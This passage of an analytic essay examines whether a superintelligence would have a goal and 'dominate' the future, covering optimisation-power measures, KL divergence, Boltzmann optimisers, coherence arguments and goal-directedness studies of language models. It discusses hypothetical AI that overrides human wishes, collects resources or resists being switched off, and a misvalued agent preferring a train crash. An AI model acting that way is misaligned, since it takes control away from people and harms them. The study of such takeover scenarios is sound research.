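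John Wentworth's version converts utilities into a probability distribution, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. A code for reporting outcomes can then give shorter messages to the more likely ones, and maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the average message length. A week in the mountains takes 2 fewer bits to report than a week at home because its utility is 2 higher. Unfortunately, the bits only restate the difference in utility, so multiplying every utility by ten turns the 2 bits into 20 without changing the preferences. The review ends without a measure that its writers find satisfactory.

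A measure for the four-step claim has to include numerical utilities, because a superintelligence acting in the real world would face gambles all the time, like the even chance of mountains or hospital. Some researchers think utilities don't belong in measures of optimisation. One commenter on the review argued that optimisation only means moving up an ordering, and that numbers become necessary when an agent has to choose between gambles, which is a reasonable way to divide up the subject.

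### Time, hardware and effort

In the comments under Armstrong's post, one reader objected that Yudkowsky's measure gives the highest score to a "brain-dead" exhaustive search, which tries every option to find the best. A defender answered that the score depends on the outcome the system actually achieves, so time limits affect it indirectly. If an AI's search takes ten years but people will smash it after one year without results, it will achieve nothing and score zero. The objector largely conceded, but pointed out that someone still has to specify the limits, because the same program would score differently with ten minutes than with ten years. The score therefore applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm.

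*Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a summary of the post that followed Yudkowsky's original one in October 2008, reports that he measures intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the system. The cube program does well on this measure because it reaches its 65 bits on a cheap computer in very little time. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* raises a problem with the division. Something is a resource only if using it means giving up something else the agent wants, so what counts as a resource depends on the agent's goals. Efficiency makes sense for a subgoal but not for an ultimate goal, since there is nothing else to save the resources for.

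When asking who controls the future, the relevant measure is total optimisation power rather than optimisation power divided by the resources used. A superintelligence that wasted nearly all of its electricity could still override what people want if it had enough electricity.

In his later work, Yudkowsky relied less on measuring optimisation power in bits. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) still uses the concept, with the example of Deep Blue steering a chessboard towards a win while the world champion Garry Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. But he concedes that the narrowness of the target "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". For studying how fast an AI might improve itself, he thought it might be wiser to reason about observable quantities.

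### Divergence in machine learning

Machine learning engineers routinely calculate a related number. They start with a trained language model, called the reference model, which gives each possible answer a probability. They then push it towards answers that score well on a reward function and measure how far the probabilities have moved, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then average these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

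The divergence agrees with Yudkowsky's measure in a simple case. If a process rules out all but the top quarter of outcomes and keeps the relative chances within that quarter the same, each remaining outcome becomes four times as likely, so the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

The simplest way to push a model towards higher reward is best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers had long used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n to calculate, in nats, how far this makes the output distribution diverge from the original model's. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The best of ten draws is bad only if all ten are, which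 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The divergence is then 0.99 bits, and it can never exceed 1 bit however many draws the program makes, because the good answer's probability can only double, from one half to one. The formula gives 2.02 bits for ten draws and keeps growing as n increases. It is nearly exact when the model has so many possible answers that it rarely produces the same one twice.

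For n = 1,000, the limit is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. An answer in the top thousandth would score about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's count, but the best of 1,000 draws is not always that good. Each doubling of n raises the limit by only about one bit, so this method soon becomes impractical. Reaching 65 bits, the score for a solved Rubik's Cube, would take about 10²⁰ draws. The small program that solves the cube reaches that score by exploiting the puzzle's structure.

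Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen answer beats a single ordinary draw with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 91 per cent for ten draws and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. Going from ten draws to a thousand can add another 6.5 bits of divergence while raising that limit by only about nine percentage points. This is a practical example of Armstrong's complaint.

Divergence measures how far a model has moved from the reference model, but not whether its answers have improved. A program that kept the worst of 1,000 answers would move the model just as far as one that kept the best. Engineers therefore report the reward alongside the divergence. They aim for a high reward with a small divergence, because a model that stays close to the reference model is likely to keep the abilities it already had.

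### An optimiser with a dial

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, August 2026) treats power as an input. It defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a target value function, a starting distribution over states of the world and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0, the distribution must stay the same. As k rises, the expected value of the target function must never fall. As k grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any given value below the maximum must approach 1.

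The definition also requires the expected value to approach its maximum. This follows automatically if values have an upper and a lower limit. If they have no upper limit, both requirements are needed, because an optimiser could otherwise raise the expected value through a tiny chance of something fantastically good while leaving the world almost certainly worthless.

The main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which makes the probability of each state proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(k × value). It is named after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same form.

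The paper's example of a railway junction shows how the formula works. Two trains approach, and an agent controls a switch for each. People would most like both trains to go straight on, and give that state a value of 0.9. If only train 2 turns, the value is 0.7, and if only train 1 turns, it is 0.4. If both turn, they crash, which has a value of 0. Suppose all four states are equally likely at the start and the agent values them as people do. At k = 1, the weights are e^0.9, e^0.7, e^0.4 and e^0, or 2.46, 2.01, 1.49 and 1. They add up to 6.97, so the best state has a probability of 2.46/6.97, or 35 per cent. The table gives the other results and the divergence from the starting distribution.

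| Power k | Both straight | Only train 2 turns | Only train 1 turns | Crash | Average value | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 35% | 29% | 21% | 14% | 0.61 | 0.07 bits |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.87 | 1.42 bits |

With four equally likely states, the divergence can't exceed 2 bits. The optimiser would approach that limit as k increased and the best state became certain. At k = 1, it has made a crash much less likely but is still far from reliable.

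Cross and colleagues use this definition to study what happens when the agent's values differ slightly from the people's. It also applies to everyday machine learning, where many training methods look for the model that maximises the reward minus β times the divergence. Engineers choose β to set how heavily they penalise divergence. As Beirami and colleagues note, the exact solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). This is a Boltzmann optimiser with k = 1/β, so engineers increase its optimisation power when they reduce the penalty.

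Sampling can closely approximate the Boltzmann distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant of best-of-n in which the program usually, but not always, picks a high-scoring answer. The gap between its output and the Boltzmann distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the guarantee gets much weaker as k rises. For rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a gap below 0.01 nats takes 28 samples at k = 1 and about 550,000 at k = 10.

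A higher k means more power only among optimisers of the same family with the same value function. In the Boltzmann formula k always multiplies the value, so an agent with k = 1 and values ten times as large behaves exactly like one with k = 10. Wentworth's version had the same problem. Cross and colleagues also allow an optimiser that goes straight to the best state at any k above zero, so with k = 0.001 it would outperform a Boltzmann optimiser with k = 10.

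### What a controller has to know

The number of outcomes limits an optimiser's power, and so do physics and information theory. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that bit must go somewhere, perhaps into a single photon of waste heat, whose state doesn't matter to anyone. In his account, optimisation is possible because people care about a few things and can move disorder into the rest.

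The example assumes that someone can force the switch into a chosen position. Suppose instead that they can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it without knowing its position leaves them as ignorant as before. If they look first, they can flip it only when it is wrong, so it will always end up right.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a general rule that covers both situations. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a switch that is equally likely to be in either position. Open-loop control is blind, meaning that the controller acts without looking at the system. Closed-loop control, or feedback, uses a measurement. Their limit is:

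uncertainty removed with feedback ≤ most that blind control could remove + information gathered

For the switch that can only be flipped, the blind term is zero, so all the control has to come from information. If the controller's sensor is right nine times out of ten, its reading supplies 0.53 bits of information. After the controller acts, the switch is in the right position nine times out of ten. Uncertainty about its position has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction equal to the information the sensor supplied.

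The blind term can be negative. In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so uncertainty may double at every step whatever a blind controller does. A controller then has to gather at least one bit of information per step to keep uncertainty from growing.

In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd explain that feedback amounts to blind control applied after a measurement has narrowed the possibilities. The blind term therefore has to be the best that the available actions could do from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) presents the limit as covering a single round of measuring and acting, so a controller that keeps measuring can go on removing uncertainty. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies similar ideas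 to reducing drag in a turbulent flow.

The limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a thermostat. However well a system reasons, it can't finely control things it knows nothing about. But the limit is only partly reassuring, because some actions lead to the same result from almost any starting point. Touchette and Lloyd's example of a blind controller is a hand brake, which works without anyone measuring the car's speed. Likewise, someone can level a street without knowing who lives there, whereas moving every household to a home it would like takes a great deal of information. If a system's target is uniform and destructive, the blind term may be large, and the system would hardly be limited by what it doesn't know.

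A process can also remove uncertainty without optimising. For example, a switch that is always set to "destroyed" has no entropy. Touchette and Lloyd say that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

### More powerful than humanity

These measures allow comparisons between processes with the same ordering, default and resource limits. The four-step claim depends on comparing a superintelligence with humanity, and they may share none of these. A cube-solving program scores 65 bits and a campaigner who swings an evenly balanced referendum scores 1 bit, but this does not show that the program is more powerful in any sense that matters to voters. Humanity also has no single ordering to count its bits against. Measured against the superintelligence's ordering, humanity would score badly simply because it was trying to do something else.

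One way round this is to give people and machines the same task, such as designing a vaccine or winning at chess, and score their results on one scale. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at others, so the comparison would have to cover many of them. A reader of Armstrong's post recommended a formal definition of universal intelligence of this kind, which averages an agent's performance over environments generated by random programs, each with its own rewards. No computer can calculate the average exactly, and it depends on the probability assigned to each environment. Anyone who defines a superintelligence by its *general* optimisation power has to make some such choice of tasks before applying the definition.

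The alternative is to put both parties in the same world and see whose ordering the result fits. Another reader suggested putting several optimisers in one room and seeing which goal state the room ends up in. This is much closer to what the claim is about. However, it only yields a general measure of power if optimisers can be ranked so that one with a far higher rank nearly always beats one with a far lower rank. The reader hypothesised that they can, but this could easily fail if one system was better at persuading people and another at building machines, because the winner would then depend on the room.

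Optimisation power scores measured in separate worlds don't show which agent would prevail if they competed. In the argument about exhaustive search, one participant granted that a simple program can have immense optimisation power when nothing opposes it, but added that its power would drop close to zero if other competent agents were trying to derail its goal. The power of a superintelligence that had only been tested alone could drop in the same way.

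## What it means for a superintelligence to have a goal

Every measure of optimisation power needs an ordering of outcomes, and the four-step claim takes that ordering from the superintelligence's goal. But in February 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Posthuman mind control* that superintelligences "probably don't have goal systems, period". He was arguing with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed how technology might transform human life.

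Yudkowsky thought that a system's choices follow from its reasoning, so anything that can reason about itself and learn rules of thumb from experience can make choices without being given goals to start with. He thought humans assume otherwise because of their emotions, which once made up the whole of their ancestors' minds and still affect beliefs as well as aims. Someone who gets angry with a man wants to hit him and also thinks worse of him. Yudkowsky added that a system's choices would change, if only slightly, as it grew more intelligent, and he called an absolutely constant goal system a chimera.

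Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action. If so, a superintelligence without goals is a contradiction in terms. He distinguished goals from emotions with the example of a shrewd military commander who may feel nothing but must still know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were to some extent describing different things. Yudkowsky meant a separate part of the mind that holds goals, whereas Bostrom meant a pattern in what the system does. A system could show such a pattern without having a separate part that holds goals, like a tree that grows back to full size although nothing in it represents that size.

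They also disagreed about whether goals last. Bostrom had said that, by definition, a being doesn't want to change its fundamental values. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because he knew it was an artefact of evolution. Bostrom agreed that fundamental values can change, but said a rational decision couldn't change them. Yudkowsky thought that religious conversion and his own history were counterexamples. His values had moved from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence), and finally to doing what is right. Bostrom answered that people can be mistaken about which of their values are fundamental, and that "do what is right" has almost no content. Yudkowsky asked whether fundamental values were then simply whatever values don't change.

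If they are, the claim that a superintelligence's fundamental values would stay the same is true by definition and predicts nothing about its behaviour. Bostrom's definition of intelligence has a similar limitation. It implies that every superintelligence has a goal, but not that anyone could state the goal beforehand or that it would be the same next year. The four-step claim requires a goal that meets both of these conditions.

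Yudkowsky later gave up his side of the argument. In 1999 he had claimed to show formally that a goal-reasoning system would generate its own goals, whatever goals it started with. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he concludes that a goal system he designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as he could make sense of the design, it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. A machine can therefore have a drastic effect on the future without having any goal that people would recognise as one.

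### Any behaviour maximises something

Economists and AI researchers often describe a goal as a utility function that the agent maximises, but every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function may assign 1 to doing exactly that. We can construct such a function for any system by assigning 1 to a history in which it does precisely what it actually does in each situation, and 0 to every other history. The system then gets the highest utility available.

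Readers of *My Naturalistic Awakening* encountered this problem in 2008. Roko, who had objected that not all minds are optimisers, described a toy universe with two states, A and B. A program that outputs A and stops maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to B. He thought a program that alternates between A and B forever maximised nothing. Another reader suggested assigning 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko replied that he had meant utilities for states of the universe, not for its whole history, because every agent trivially maximises some utility function over histories.

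But restricting utilities to momentary states rules out too much. As another commenter pointed out, someone who values only pleasure doesn't value any single snapshot of the universe, since feeling pleasure takes time. Keeping a promise is another example, because no snapshot shows whether anyone made a promise in the past.

If any utility function over histories can count as a goal, the claim that a superintelligence would achieve its goal is empty. Even a system that people switched off on its first day would have achieved its goal if its utility function gave the top score to the history in which that happened. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence's goal will prevail therefore has to say which utility functions count as goals.

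### When a goal shortens the description

Yudkowsky guards against orderings chosen after the fact by counting the bits needed to describe them. This also excludes the twitching creature, because its made-up utility function takes as long to state as its behaviour. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he extends the safeguard into a test for whether a system has a goal. Mentioning the goal must save more bits in describing the system's behaviour than are needed to state the goal and to suppose that there is a goal-seeker at all. Some of the evidence is used to work out the system's preferences and power, and only the rest can confirm that it has a goal.

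Suppose someone records 100 yes-or-no choices by an unfamiliar machine. Writing them all out takes 100 bits. The hypothesis that the machine is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees takes perhaps 40 bits to state, and it predicts 90 per cent of the choices correctly. Recording the hypothesis's errors takes about 0.47 bits per choice, or 47 bits. The total is 87 bits, so describing the machine by its goal saves 13 bits. After only 50 choices, the total would have been 63 bits, more than the 50 needed to write out the choices.

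As the bottle cap showed, a description of a system in terms of a goal also has to work better than any short description that doesn't mention one. Yudkowsky notes that whether it does depends on who is describing the system. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict people from the regularities of their brains, treating them like moving parts in a machine, and have no use for the idea that people have goals.

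Seeing how a system responds when circumstances change can help show whether it has a goal. A LessWrong commenter imagined two robots that behave identically, painting everything blue, until someone installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue to people. One robot presses the button and stops painting, while the other keeps painting. "It paints things blue" adequately describes the second robot. The first is better described as having the goal of making as many things as possible look blue to humans, because that explains both why it painted and why it pressed the button.

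Under this test, the four-step claim would mean that somebody could predict the future better from a fairly short statement of the system's target than from what people want. But the test depends on the system pursuing its target competently, or at least on our knowing how competently it does so.

### Bad players and players who want to lose

Suppose Anna plays chess and loses. She may be a weak player who wanted to win, or a strong player who wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent what someone wants as a reward function, and call whatever turns it into behaviour, including biases and mistakes, the "planner". Many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. The table applies their construction to Anna.

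| What Anna wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | As a weak player does |
| To lose | As a weak player would if she wanted the opposite of what she does want |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these moves | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly these moves | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

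Observing more behaviour doesn't help identify a person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and they show that any reward function is still compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner.

A machine that acts on the wrong reward function can fall far short of the best outcome. Suppose a machine has to press one of two buttons for Anna, each worth an unknown amount between −1 and 1 to her. If it presses the left button, and that one is worth −1 while the right one is worth 1, it falls short by 2, the largest shortfall possible. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected shortfall to 1, and no other strategy reduces it further. This is a small case of a general result that, whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its expected shortfall at least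 half the maximum.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but this does not single out the first row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any description has to contain enough information to reproduce Anna's moves. The last three rows contain hardly more than that, so they are among the shortest possible. The second row is about as short as the first, because reversing two signs turns one into the other.

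The first row is probably longer than the last three. A sensible account of a person has to specify where her choices fall short of her aims and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account would have to include the size of this effect, and even why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and change with the order in which questions are asked, so these judgements contain information that is not in the behaviour.

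This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Anna is one symbol long. But anyone who thinks that simplicity would pick out the sensible account has to show why. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People routinely agree about each other's wishes, so they must share such assumptions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and argues that having preferences is an interpretation of an agent rather than a fact about it. The interpretation seems like a fact because humans instinctively interpret each other in the same way.

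The result is less damaging to claims about a superintelligence than it might seem, because all five accounts of Anna predict the same moves. Someone can therefore predict how the future will go without knowing which account of the system's wants is right. Which account is right matters when the system changes. If Anna takes lessons, she will start to win if she is a weak player who wants to win, but not if she is a strong player who wants to lose. Similarly, even if people had observed everything a clumsy AI system did, they couldn't tell from that what it would aim for after becoming much more capable.

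The ambiguity also affects human preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system overrides people's preferences when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves those preferences very badly. This definition is useful, but we can't apply it to Anna until we choose a row of the table.

### Money pumps

One argument for expecting a superintelligence to have a consistent utility function, whatever its makers intended, is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, an agent that owns a flat in Lisbon might prefer a flat in Madrid to the one in Lisbon, one in Rome to the one in Madrid, and the one in Lisbon to the one in Rome. If it will pay €100 for each swap it prefers, after three swaps it is back in Lisbon and €300 poorer. Someone could repeat this until the agent had no money left, which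 is why philosophers call the arrangement a money pump.

Money pumps are supposed to justify a set of rules, or axioms, for preferences. In the best-known set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, there are four:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
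- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs every other at any odds, however small.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent's preferences obey these rules if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. This makes its preferences much easier to describe. With ten outcomes, for example, ten numbers are enough to determine every choice among the infinitely many possible gambles.

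A capable agent should then come to look like an expected utility maximiser. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), an essay by Rohin Shah, acknowledges the argument's merits but disputes the conclusion that people draw from it. An agent that breaks the rules follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in some situations. Humans shouldn't expect to catch a superintelligence doing this, because it could notice any such mistake that they could.

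### Coherence without goals

Shah objects that an agent can look coherent without having a goal in any worrying sense. For the agent with the three flats, paying to swap them is a mistake only if it cares about money. If its utility function gives the highest score to the history in which it keeps paying to swap flats, it has done perfectly. The axioms exclude no behaviour, so they can't imply that a system would collect resources or resist people who tried to switch it off. For example, in a world without chance, most of the theorem doesn't apply. All that remains is that the agent ranks outcomes consistently, and nobody would infer from that alone that it was going to take over the world.

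Most people who replied to the argument accept its logic but deny that it settles the matter. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The description-length test suggests a possible connection. A utility function short enough to help predict the system is much more like an ordinary goal than one that merely lists the system's behaviour.

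Katja Grace argues that there is still pressure towards coherence. A system that keeps failing to satisfy its own preferences has a reason to change, even though an outsider could invent a utility function that counted those failures as successes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise finds some pressure towards coherence, but not that systems must become coherent. This pressure doesn't favour any particular set of preferences. The owner of the flats could become consistent by ranking Lisbon first, by ranking Rome first, or by deciding that it enjoys moving house. An agent with badly inconsistent preferences may not even consider consistency an improvement.

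The argument depends on a further premise, that the system cares about outcomes. Some of Shah's readers think training makes this premise true. If engineers reward a system for its later results, a strategy that goes round in circles and wastes energy scores poorly, so training removes it. This reply seems to me stronger than the theorem, but it is a different kind of argument.

The claim that a superintelligence would be goal-directed is a claim about how people train AI systems, so evidence can count for or against it. Shah now thinks goal-directed systems are more likely than he once did, because he gives more weight to the possibility that trial-and-error training will produce powerful AI, though he doesn't think the matter is clear.

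### Preferences with gaps

Another objection is to completeness. Someone choosing between careers as a pianist and as a doctor may prefer neither. This need not be a tie. If it were, they would choose the pianist's job once it paid €1,000 more, but many people would still have no preference, which means there is a gap in their preferences.

A gap in an agent's preferences can also lead it to lose money, though the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that a simple rule prevents this. Suppose an agent holds the offer of the better-paid pianist's job. It swaps this for the doctor's job, which it doesn't rank lower, and then swaps the doctor's job for the pianist's job without the extra €1,000. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a worse offer than it started with. Under Thornley's rule, the agent never chooses an option that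 it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up the better-paid pianist's job, it refuses the worse-paid version and keeps the doctor's job. It therefore avoids the dominated strategy while still having the gap.

Thornley also points out that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's don't mention dominated strategies. They show what follows from the axioms, not whether breaking an axiom leads to a loss. One commenter thought the essay was wrong and that Thornley had to argue harder against completeness and other ways of constructing a money pump. John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more specific reply in *Why Not Subagents?*, also from 2023. They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. The members can often all expect to gain by agreeing beforehand how to settle their disagreements, for instance at random, and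 this agreement closes the gaps. If that is right, a capable agent might complete its preferences even if nobody was exploiting it.

Another philosopher, Adam Bales, examines the whole argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and concludes that it fails, although he thinks the way it fails helps show how to model advanced AI. The argument is also doubtful in practice, because an agent loses money to a money pump only if somebody operates one, and few could do that to a system that outthinks everyone around it. Pressure towards consistency would then have to come from the system's training, from competition with similar systems, or from its own efforts to avoid waste.

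### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have begun to measure how far AI systems behave as if they had goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The method uses a candidate utility function to predict behaviour, making an action exponentially more likely the more utility it brings, as in the Boltzmann formula. The score is how much better the best such prediction is than a uniform guess.

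Suppose a mouse reaches a fork with cheese to the left or the right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit, and one that ignores it scores 0. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.28, because the cheese is just as useful for predicting its behaviour. So the measure shows whether behaviour depends on a goal but not whether the system seeks or avoids it, much as Anna's moves don't reveal whether she wants to win. The candidate utility functions also need limits, because if they include every utility function over histories, any fully predictable behaviour gets the top score and the triviality problem returns.

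A system might score low on a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with building blocks that required gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. They also tested the necessary abilities separately, then compared each model's result on the whole task with the result those abilities should have allowed. For example, if a model using its abilities fully would be expected to build a 90-centimetre tower, and a random builder would reach 50 centimetres, then a 70-centimetre tower would be halfway between random building and full use of the model's abilities.

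Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, differed from task performance, and changed only moderately when the researchers added encouragement to the instructions. The tests used short tasks and models from early 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. They also tested goals that a person had just given the model, whereas the four-step claim is about a goal that would persist after people stopped wanting it.

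In *Utility Engineering*, also from 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals that nobody had assigned. They repeatedly asked language models which of two states of affairs they would prefer, then fitted utilities to the answers. A single set of utilities fitted the answers of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. The researchers also looked for cycles like the one with the three flats. Random preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' preferences did so in fewer than 1 per cent.

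Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. In their 2025 paper *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that the values models appear to have in surveys depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. For instance, a model forced to choose between two options can appear to prefer one when it would otherwise have rated them equal. Even perfectly consistent answers would only show how a model responds to questions about hypothetical outcomes, not whether it would act to bring those outcomes about.

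### Systematic and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and studies failures. The researchers ran models on the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the systematic part, and variance is the part that changes randomly from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 0 and a model always answers 10, its average squared error is 100 and its incoherence is 0 per cent. If it answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half, its average squared error is still 100, but its incoherence is 100 per cent.

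Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and leading models they tested. The effect of size varied with the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learnt the right objective sooner than they learnt to pursue it consistently. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

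Readers on LessWrong replied that the paper's claims are too strong. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model's squared error is 100, of which 90 is bias and 10 is variance, and a larger model's is 10, of which 2 is bias and 8 is variance. Incoherence has risen from 10 to 80 per cent, yet the larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less. Wrong answers in a test are also poor evidence about goals, because a model that fails an exam question isn't necessarily aiming at anything else. And a defender of the coherence argument could say that it might apply to a larger process, such as a model working with tools and checking its results, but never applied to a single attempt by a single model.

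Averaging 100 independent attempts reduces random error, cutting the variance to a hundredth of a single attempt's, but leaves the bias unchanged. A system that can try things out in private and compare the results before acting could therefore be much more consistent than the model inside it. This doesn't help when the system gets only one chance and can't undo a mistake.

### Is the claim false or only imprecise?

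The measurements don't show that any present-day system has a single fixed utility function, and people don't have one either. So it matters whether a superintelligence would need one for its goal to determine the future.

A system whose actions are randomly inconsistent can still usefully, if imprecisely, be said to pursue a goal. For example, a system might move the world one step towards a target 60 per cent of the time and one step away the rest of the time. After 25 steps, its expected progress is 5 steps, but luck typically changes that by about 5 in either direction, so the target is a poor guide to the result. After 1,000 steps, the expected progress is 200 and luck typically changes it by only about 31. Someone who knew the target could then predict where the world was going, even though each step looks close to a coin toss. This calculation assumes that steps add up and that the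 system can recover from its mistakes. If one wrong step could destroy the system or the target, the system's slight preference for the target might never have time to affect the outcome.

Gaps in a system's preferences also limit the claim. A system might firmly prefer every future with many computers to every future with few, and have no other preferences. Its goal would then determine whether there were many computers or few, but the rest of the future would depend on other factors, possibly including what people wanted.

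The claim that a superintelligence's goal would determine the future is harder to defend if the system has different aims in different circumstances and nothing links them. *Contra strong coherence* contrasts a system that always maximises one simple utility function with a system of habits, each of which past rewards have tied to a particular context. The two can behave alike in familiar situations and very differently in extreme ones. The paper leaves open whether the habits, which are closer to how humans work, count as goal-directedness. If a system of habits became extremely powerful, it might cause much of the future, but the claim would be false because the system would have no single goal from which that future could be predicted.

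People could still lose their say over the future if a superintelligence had no goal. Yudkowsky's 1997 design, as he later understood it, would have filled space with tools that served no purpose, and a system of powerful habits might do something equally pointless. Without a goal, nobody could predict the result from a stated target or hope to protect people by getting that target right. Whether human wishes would still make a difference is a separate question, which depends on how the outcome would change if people wanted something else.

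## What "dominate" means when two optimisers share a world

People use the word "dominate" for at least three relationships between a powerful system and everyone else:

- Outcome dominance: what happens depends on the system's goal and hardly at all on what the others want.
- Restricted choice: the others' wishes make a difference, but only within a range that the system leaves them. A pet cat chooses where to sleep, but its owner decides whether it has kittens.
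- Unused power: the system could override the others but doesn't. A landlord who can evict his tenants at any time may leave them in peace for thirty years.

The four-step claim is about outcome dominance. Restricted choice may be nearly as bad or may hardly matter, depending on how wide the range of choices is. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses game theory to ask whether people and AI would keep benefiting each other. Mohseni notes that domestication benefits both species, even though one gains great influence over the other's reproduction and care. If AI were far more capable than humans, humans could be the domesticated partner.

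### Changing one side's goal at a time

In principle, we can test for outcome dominance by changing what people want while holding the system's goal fixed, then changing the system's goal while holding what people want fixed, and comparing how much the outcome changes each time. The system dominates the outcome if changing its goal makes a large difference and changing what people want makes almost none.

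The other two relationships give different results. Under restricted choice, the outcome changes when people's preferences among the remaining options change, but not when they start to want something outside those options. Under unused power, people get what they want, and would still do so if their wants changed, but not if the system's goal changed.

The test measures whose wants the outcome depends on, not whether people are harmed. If a system happened to want exactly what people want, they would not discover that it dominated the outcome until they changed their minds.

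The result also depends on which changes one tries. If residents can change the colour of their city's buses, that is little evidence that they can decide whether the city should exist. A fair comparison makes the same change to each side's wishes, on a question both care about.

### Two optimisers at a junction

The model below is an invented illustration, not a published result. It uses the railway junction of Cross and colleagues, who also describe an agent whose values went slightly wrong in training. The agent rates three of the four states exactly as people do, including 0.9 for both trains going straight on. But it rates the crash 1.0, whereas people rate it 0.

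Suppose humans and the agent both push on the switches, the humans with power h and the agent with power a. If the four states are equally likely to begin with, the Boltzmann formula extends naturally to two parties:

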